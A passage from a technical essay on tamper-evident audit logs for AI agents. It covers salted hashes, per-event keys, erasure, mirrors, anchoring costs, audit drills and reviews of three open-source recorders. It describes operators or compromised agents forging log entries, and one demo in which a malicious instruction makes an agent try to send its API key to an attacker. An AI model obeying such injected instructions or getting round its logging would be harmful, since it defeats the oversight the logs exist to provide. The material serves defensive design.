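| Nine-digit number with a secret 2-byte salt | 6.6 × 10¹³ | About 7.6 days |
| Known number with a secret 16-byte salt | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²³ years |

In the last row, the attacker already suspects a particular customer and only wants to confirm it. Even that is out of reach.

The salt has to be secret, because an attacker who sees it can try all billion numbers in ten seconds. Websites often store a salt next to each hashed password, which defeats ready-made lookup tables but doesn't prevent this kind of guessing. Each value also needs its own salt. If the recorder used one salt for the whole log, every entry about the same customer would contain the same hash, and the operator couldn't erase one customer's link without breaking everyone else's.

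The format in Emirdag's April draft shows how easily a designer can overlook this. When the operator removes a sensitive value before signing, the record keeps a "redaction receipt" with the value's location, its SHA-256 hash, the policy applied and the time. The receipt has no field for a salt, so an operator would have to add one to the value itself before hashing. If the location is a field for customer numbers, an attacker also knows what to guess.

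Anchoring only a Merkle root makes guessing harder, because an attacker who has just the root doesn't know the other hashes in the tree. But anyone who receives an event record with its inclusion proof can test guesses against that record, so the salt is necessary even if no individual hash is written to the chain.

The EDPB also suggests a perfectly hiding commitment, which reveals nothing about a value even to someone with unlimited computing power. A toy version of the well-known Pedersen commitment multiplies 2ᵐ by 3ʳ and keeps the remainder after division by 23, where m is the value and r is a random number, both between 0 and 10. The result is 3 both for m = 4 with r = 6 and for m = 7 with r = 7. Every possible m has some r that gives 3, so nobody can tell from the result which m the recorder used.

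The drawback for an audit log is that an operator able to compute the second pair could commit to a 4 and later claim it was a 7. Nobody can do this today with numbers of realistic size, but a large quantum computer could. A salted SHA-256 hash lacks absolute secrecy but binds the operator more firmly to its original record, so it seems the better choice for evidence.

### A separate key for each event

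A salt protects the hash, but the operator also has to store the event's content, which an investigator may need to read. The Flight Recorder derives its epoch and event keys with HKDF, a standard one-way function for making keys:

Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, epoch t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event i)

With the deletion's key, kₜ,ᵢ, the auditor can decrypt the payload and compare its hash with the payload hash in the event record. The key can't decrypt any other event's payload, because nobody can derive Kₜ from kₜ,ᵢ.

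Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this works only in a cooperative audit, since a court could demand Kₜ or the master secret instead. For future work, they suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that an event followed a policy without revealing the event's content.

The unencrypted fields can also disclose personal information. The tool name "approve_sick_leave" and a timestamp may by themselves reveal private information about an employee. An operator also can't undo the disclosure of a key, because the auditor may have saved the decrypted text.

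The scheme as the paper describes it has another gap, because it hashes the unencrypted payload without a salt. Someone who knows the system well may be able to predict the whole payload except for the customer number, and can then find that number from the hash in about ten seconds without any key. The recorder can fix this by adding 16 random bytes to each payload before hashing and encrypting it.

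### Erasure by destroying keys

Per-event keys also allow a kind of erasure, often called crypto-shredding. When the operator destroys the key, every encrypted copy of the payload becomes unreadable, including copies the operator can't reach. If the salt was inside the payload, it is lost as well, so nobody can use the remaining hash to confirm a guess about the payload. The chain, the Merkle tree and the anchors still verify, because they depend on the event record, not the payload.

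With derived keys, however, deleting kₜ,ᵢ achieves nothing while Kₜ exists, since anyone who has Kₜ can compute the same key again in microseconds. Deleting Kₜ isn't enough while the master secret exists. Suppose the log has 1,000 epochs of 100 events, and the operator has to erase one event. It would need to:

1. Derive and save the other 99 event keys in that epoch.
2. Derive and save the other 999 epoch keys.
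3. Destroy the event's key, its epoch key and the master secret, including every backup.
4. Choose a new master secret for future epochs.

The 1,098 saved keys take up only about 35 kilobytes, but the procedure is easy to get wrong. Giving every event an independent random key from the start is simpler. For 100,000 events, the keys take up 3.2 megabytes, and the operator can destroy one without affecting the rest. If the recorder instead uses one key per customer, deleting that key erases everything about that person. Either way, the erasure fails if a copy of the key survives in an old backup.

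Encrypted personal data may become readable even after the operator destroys the key. The EDPB points out that such data is still personal data, and that somebody may break the cipher or already have the key. Pinned copies on IPFS can outlast the operator's control over them, and an upload to Arweave is meant to be permanent. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, without naming the algorithms, are a reminder that encryption can become insecure while the data is still stored. Encrypted payloads therefore belong with parties who will delete them on request, with key destruction as a second safeguard.

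A dishonest operator could also misuse erasure. In the dispute, it could destroy the key to the 16:02 entry at 18:00 and claim that someone had made a privacy request. The recorder should log each key's destruction with the date and legal reason, but not the person's name. The contract can require the operator to notify the customer before destroying a key and to suspend deletions once a dispute begins. An outside auditor can hold a second copy of the keys, but then a genuine erasure requires the auditor to destroy its copy too.

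### Passwords and personal data in a Git history

Git makes accidental disclosure hard to undo. If an agent commits a settings file that contains the database password and deletes the file in the next commit, the password is still in the earlier commit and in every clone and mirror of the repository.

If a password gets into the log, the first step is to replace it immediately, because somebody may have already copied it and cleaning the history doesn't undo that. Once the database rejects the old password, the copy in the log is mostly harmless. This remedy doesn't work for a customer's date of birth, which can't be replaced.

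Personal data therefore has to come out of the history itself. The add-on git filter-repo can remove a file from every commit:

```
git filter-repo --path exports/customers.csv --invert-paths
```

The cleaned history needs a force push to each remote, which a well-configured backup rejects. The cleaned history also no longer matches the old anchors, and an outsider can't tell from the hashes alone whether the operator removed a spreadsheet or an inconvenient log entry.

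An outside auditor can link the old anchors to the new history. Before anyone deletes the old history, the auditor checks it against its anchor, compares it with the new one and confirms that only the spreadsheet is missing. The auditor then signs a statement containing both commit hashes, and the operator anchors it. After that, all parties delete the old copies by hand, including the auditor's backup and any copies the hosting companies still hold. Anyone who later relies on the link has to trust the auditor's statement, because the old history is no longer available to check.

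An operator can avoid most of this by committing only event records and encrypted payloads. If a customer's data turns up in a payload, destroying one key makes the data unreadable in every clone and mirror without changing any commit hash. A filter should remove passwords before the recorder hashes the event, and since no filter catches everything, the agent's passwords should also expire quickly.

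## What does a complete design look like, and what does it cost to run?

The example design is for an agent that logs 100,000 events a day, a little over one a second, for a customer who may later dispute what it did. The operator, the customer and an outside auditor each run part of the system below. The services cost roughly $1,900 a year, and the staff who maintain them cost several times as much.

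### The parts

The recorder runs on its own machine, between the agent and its tools, and keeps the tools' passwords there. It chains and signs each event, closes an epoch after 100 events or two minutes, whichever comes first, and pushes the event records to the operator's main Git host. Two mirrors pull from that host, one on GitLab in the customer's account and the other on a small server that the auditor rents from a different company. Every hour, the recorder also packs that hour's records and encrypted payloads into a bundle, which two services pin on IPFS.

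The payloads stay out of Git because of their size. GitHub's *Repository limits* recommends at most 10 GB per repository and advises storing machine-generated files elsewhere. If payloads average 4 KB (a guess), they would add 400 MB a day and reach 10 GB in 25 days. The records, at 512 bytes per event, grow by 51 MB a day, or 19 GB a year per copy. The recorder therefore starts a new repository every quarter and writes the old one's last commit hash into the new one's first commit. GitHub also recommends no more than six pushes a minute and 3,000 entries in a directory. One push a minute, with one folder per day and one file per epoch, stays within both limits.

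According to GitLab's *Pull from a remote repository*, pull mirroring requires a paid plan and runs about 30 minutes after the previous pull. By default, it stops updating a branch that has diverged and doesn't copy deletions, both of which suit an audit log. The same page suggests "Overwrite diverged branches" to prevent failed updates, but the customer should leave this option off because it would let a rewrite at the source replace their copy. The customer should also leave automatic pipelines off, because they run with the credentials of whoever set up the mirror.

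Each event should include the version number of its format. The documentation of waxseal, an open-source logging library, describes a production system that added fields to its hashed data without recording the change. Every old row then failed verification, although nobody had tampered with them.

### Who holds the keys

| Key or account | Holder |
|---|---|
| The agent's login, which reaches only the recorder's tool gateway | Agent |
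| Signing key, push credential and anchoring wallet | Recorder's machine, run by a team that doesn't develop the agent |
| Administrator account at the main Git host; first pinning account | Operator |
| GitLab mirror; second pinning account | Customer |
| Second mirror; key that can appoint a new anchoring key | Auditor |
| Payload keys | Operator, with a spare copy at the auditor |

No single company login or password manager should open accounts held by two different parties. Before the agent starts work, the contract lists the recorder's public key, the first commit hash, the mirrors' addresses, the timestamp authority and, if the operator uses a blockchain, the smart contract and sender addresses.

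### An ordinary day

| When | Job | Run by |
|---|---|---|
| Every event | Write, chain and sign it | Recorder |
| Every 100 events or two minutes | Close the epoch and, optionally, anchor its root on a layer 2 | Recorder |
| Every minute | Push finished epochs to the main Git host | Recorder |
| Every ten minutes | Fetch, and refuse any rewrite | Auditor's server |
| About every 30 minutes | Pull | Customer's GitLab mirror |
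| Every hour | Pin the bundle, log its CID, and stamp the latest commit through OpenTimestamps and a timestamp authority | Recorder |
| 01:00 | Complete pending Bitcoin proofs and commit all new proofs to Git | Recorder |
| 02:00 | Recompute the roots, count the anchors and timestamps, and fetch one random bundle | Auditor's server |

Suppose the agent deletes the customer table at 16:02. The epoch closes by 16:04, the record reaches the main host by 16:05, and the auditor's server has it by 16:15. The signed timestamp follows at 17:00. An operator who wants to add an approval after the fact has until about 16:15, or until 16:04 if it anchors every epoch on a layer 2.

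The layer-2 anchors therefore shorten the compromise window by about eleven minutes in this design. The auditor could achieve most of that reduction at no charge by fetching every minute. The anchors are worth paying for mainly because someone who trusts neither the auditor nor the timestamp authority can still check them.

### A year's budget

The storage estimate is consistent with figures from other software. A million entries take up 567 MB in GuardClaw, a recorder for AI agents, and a thousand events take up 518 KB in hark, another recorder. Both are close to the 512 bytes per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. Compression reduces the hark figure to 79 KB. Encrypted data hardly compresses, so the recorder has to compress payloads before it encrypts them.

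Filebase's *Compare IPFS storage costs before you pin at scale* lists April 2026 pinning prices of $7.50 a month for Filebase's 500 GB plan and $20 a month for Pinata. With 4 KB payloads, each set of bundles grows by about 165 GB a year, so the Filebase plan would hold one set for three years before extra charges begin.

The amounts marked "assumed" in this table are placeholders for an operator's own figures:

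| Item | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two pinning services | ($7.50 + $20) × 12 | $330 |
| GitLab paid seat | $30 × 12, assumed | $360 |
| Two small servers, for the recorder and the auditor | $10 × 12 × 2, assumed | $240 |
| OpenTimestamps | Free | $0 |
| Signed timestamps | 8,760 at 1 cent, assumed | $88 |
| Layer-2 anchors, optional | 1,000 a day at $0.0023 | $840 |
| **Services** | | **$1,858** |
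| Operator's staff: alarms, failed jobs, key changes, test fetches | 100 hours at $100, assumed | $10,000 |
| Auditor: four drills and follow-up of alarms | 30 hours at $200, assumed | $6,000 |
| **Total** | | **$17,858** |

Setting everything up might take another 80 hours, or $8,000, in the first year.

The design costs about $49 to run per 100,000 events. The $2.30 that Bindschaedler and colleagues project covers only the blockchain fee. Halving the staff hours would save $8,000, almost ten times as much as dropping the layer 2, so an operator should work on reliable automation before comparing chains.

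Anchoring is also the least predictable cost. At late-2026 fees, before the data fee, 1,000 anchors a day on Base would cost about $235 a year, and hourly anchors would cost about $6. Hourly anchors on Ethereum's main chain would cost about $70 a year at late-2026 fees, but about $60,000 at the gas and ether prices the researchers assumed. The recorder should have a spending limit, and the contract should specify what happens when the recorder reaches it.

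### What survives a single failure

In the table, "survives" means the layer still provides a sound copy or commitment. "Detects" means someone who checks the layer would notice the problem.

| Failure | Local chain | Outside mirrors | Pinned bundles | Timestamps | Layer-2 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's stolen agent credentials also open the recorder's machine | Fails | Survive, detect a rewrite | Customer's pin survives | Survive, detect a rewrite | Survive, detect a rewrite |
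| Dishonest operator rewrites an old entry | Fails | Survive, detect | Customer's pin survives | Survive, detect | Survive, detect |
| GitLab closes the customer's account | Survives | Auditor's copy survives; failed logins detect | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| One pin lapses | Survives | Survive, but hold no payloads | Other pin survives; test fetch detects | Survive | Survive |
| Operator loses a timestamp's proof file | Survives | Survive, with a spare proof if it was already in Git | Survive | Work again with the spare; drill detects | Survive |
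| Layer 2 stops | Survives | Survive | Survive | Survive | Old anchors survive; the gap detects |

The first row assumes a badly configured system. If the stolen credentials give access only to the agent's tools, every layer stays intact, but none detects the theft, because the log records the thief's commands as the agent's own. The theft is discovered only if someone notices that the commands are unusual.

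The timestamps in the second row help only because the mirrors hold the proof files. A proof made since the last 01:00 run exists only on the recorder's machine, so an operator could still lose or delete it. Committing the signed tokens every hour would close most of this gap.

If the operator destroys the payload keys, both pins still hold the bundles, but nobody can read them without the auditor's spare copy of the keys. A single cause, such as an expired company card, could also stop the operator's pinning account, the recorder's server and the supply of ether to the wallet in the same month. The customer therefore pays for its own pin and mirror.

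### A drill by an outsider

An outsider with read access to the mirrors can test the system using the published keys and addresses. Suppose the outsider picks the hour from 16:00 to 17:00 on 3 November.

1. The outsider clones the log from both mirrors, confirms that the histories agree, and checks that they begin with the commit named in the contract.
2. A program recomputes every record's hash, follows the chain, looks for gaps in the sequence numbers and checks the signatures with the published key.
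3. The program rebuilds the epoch roots. The outsider lists everything the published address has anchored and matches each anchor with an epoch. An anchor without an epoch may belong to a second log.
4. The outsider checks the hour's signed timestamp and its Bitcoin proof, using a local Bitcoin node, and compares their times with those in the entries.
5. From a machine with no copy of the log, the outsider fetches the hour's bundle by its CID and checks the blocks.
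6. The outsider picks one event at random and asks the operator for its key. After decryption, the payload's hash has to match the hash in the event record.

Computing time is not an obstacle. On a small cloud machine, hark verified 100,000 events in 276 milliseconds. At GuardClaw's published rate of about 9,200 entries a second, a day's log takes 11 seconds and a year's log about 66 minutes.

The first five steps don't need the operator's cooperation, but the sixth does. The verifier by Bindschaedler and colleagues returns one of three results: verified, tampered or incomplete. A missing key or payload should count as incomplete, since the operator may have erased it lawfully. If the operator can't show a logged reason for the erasure, the outsider should report that too.

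The drill should also include a deliberately damaged log, because on an intact log a checker that approves everything gives the same result as one that works. hark can generate test logs with a corrupted event or a missing end. In the demonstration for halo-record, a third open-source recorder, users can delete a line and see the deletion flagged in the report. A competent forger would also reseal the whole chain after deleting a line, so the outsider should do the same and confirm that the log still fails the comparison with the mirrors and anchors.

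### Why an unchecked anchor detects nothing

An anchor is a stored number, and no blockchain or timestamp authority checks the log against it. If the operator rewrites the 16:02 entry at 18:00, the log no longer matches the root anchored at 16:04, but the mismatch goes unnoticed until someone rebuilds the root from the operator's current log. By then the mirrors' owners may have deleted the original under a retention rule, in which case the mismatch proves that something changed but nobody can find out what.

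Each epoch root depends on all earlier ones, so a watcher that recomputes the full log and compares only the latest root will find a change anywhere before it. But the watcher has to examine the same log that the operator gives the customer. Otherwise the operator can keep the original on the mirrors and send the customer an altered export.

Someone also has to notice when anchors are missing. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record and posts as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, argues that a missed checkpoint is visible and that the customer will notice it. This is true only if the customer has something that counts checkpoints and a person who reads the alarm. The GitLab mirror, for example, stops trying after 14 failed attempts, and according to the documentation the failure appears on the project's dashboard or the mirror's settings page. A customer who never opens either page may not know for months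 that the mirror has stopped.

The documentation of arcaeon-ledger, another open-source logger, warns that security depends on the longest gap between outside copies of the latest hash, not the average gap. If an hourly timestamping job fails over a weekend and leaves a 60-hour gap, the average gap for a 30-day month rises only from 60 to about 65 minutes. But an operator who controlled the other copies would have had two and a half days to rewrite the log.

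### What the open-source recorders do

An operator can use existing software for the recorder, but none of the following three provides the whole design.

According to its documentation, halo-record puts each event into canonical JSON (RFC 8785), includes the previous record's hash and hashes the result with SHA-256. It uses no signature or secret key, so anyone can check a log, but anyone who can write to the file can also alter records and recompute the hashes. It stores only a hash and a redacted summary of each tool call's arguments, so an auditor who needs the full arguments has to get them from another source. The documentation doesn't mention a salt, and without one, short values such as customer numbers could be guessed from their hashes.

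Nothing leaves the operator's machine unless the operator turns on a witness. The witness receives only the number of records and the latest hash, and the example in the documentation stores both in a local file. Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record* that a witness the operator runs proves nothing to the customer. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness. He told Zorz that most users so far were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

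The project's slogan, "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", is therefore wrong for a log without an outside witness. The documentation acknowledges that the operator could delete a bad day and reseal the chain, but still says that such a log proves nobody edited it. The operator could reseal an edited log just as easily, as a reader of the *Show HN* thread suspected. The documentation also overstates what a witness can do when it describes one as the way to establish completeness. A count and a hash can show that a witnessed record has disappeared, but not that an action bypassed the recorder. Such a bypass is a realistic risk because the recorder runs inside the agent's own process.

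GuardClaw also chains canonical JSON with SHA-256 and adds an Ed25519 signature to every entry. Version 0.8.2 can keep the signing key in a separate process or a cloud key service, which prevents a compromised agent from simply copying it. But in the documented example, the agent's program sends its own entries to that process for signing, so a compromised agent could still get a false entry signed.

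According to the documentation for version 0.7.0, someone who steals the signing key can rewrite history, and GuardClaw has no trusted timestamps. The operator can do the same because it already has the key. Anchoring the end of the log and replacing a key were still in a draft specification, and the export function rejected logs signed with more than one key. The newer documentation adds Merkle inclusion proofs but mentions no outside anchor. It also states that nobody has independently audited GuardClaw and that its developers know of no large production deployment.

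The third recorder, hark, is the closest to the design above. It runs the agent on Linux in a closed network whose only exit is the recorder. The agent gets placeholder passwords, and the recorder substitutes the real ones only for approved hosts. In the project's demonstration, a malicious instruction makes the agent try to send its API key to an attacker. The recorder blocks the connection, and the agent has only the placeholder key. This setup would stop an agent from using a password it found in a settings file to reach the database unseen.

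hark signs a Merkle root at the end of its chain and can submit it to Sigstore's public log. If a run has no such anchor, the verifier reports "integrity only, no non-equivocation". hark seems to commit to a run only once it has finished, so an agent that works all day would have a long compromise window unless the operator splits its work into short runs. The software is at version 0.1, so operators should test it well before relying on it.

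| | halo-record | GuardClaw | hark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between events | Hash chain | Hash chain | Hash chain and Merkle tree |
| Signature | None | Every entry | Merkle root |
| What can leave the operator's control | Count and latest hash, with an outside witness | Nothing, unless the operator copies it out | Signed root, in a public log |

With any of them, the operator still has to add the mirrors, the pinned bundles and the hourly timestamps.

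### Three versions of the design

A hobbyist with a public agent can run a version of this for free. At 1,000 events a day, the records take up about 187 MB a year, so Pinata's free gigabyte of storage would last five years. Hourly bundles would reach the free plan's 500-file limit in three weeks, but weekly bundles would take more than nine years. A friend's computer can fetch the public repository every day, and OpenTimestamps can stamp the latest commit. The hobbyist should keep other people's data out of the log, because followers may have copied it before anyone asks for its removal.

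The audit log of a company's internal agent needs protection mainly from the agent itself and from intruders. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for this. The security team should own the storage account, and the agent's developers should have no access rights to it. A daily signed timestamp is cheap and worth adding, because an internal log can end up as evidence against an outsider years later. The company can leave out the customer's mirror, the pins and the blockchain, but its internal auditors should still run the drill, perhaps twice a year.

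When agents from two organisations work together, each organisation needs its own log and a mirror of the other's. An agent that delegates a task sends the hash of its own event with the request. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend a signed token that states how much authority the agent is delegating. In the database dispute, such a token might permit reading the customer table but not deleting it. Without the token, the logs would show who asked for the task, but the two sides could still dispute what the request allowed.

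The researchers think a transparency log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the two organisations can agree on an auditor in advance. Whichever they choose has to be in place before the incident. Organisations already in dispute can still exchange complete copies of their logs, sign each other's latest hashes and suspend all deletion, but this protects the records only from that day on.
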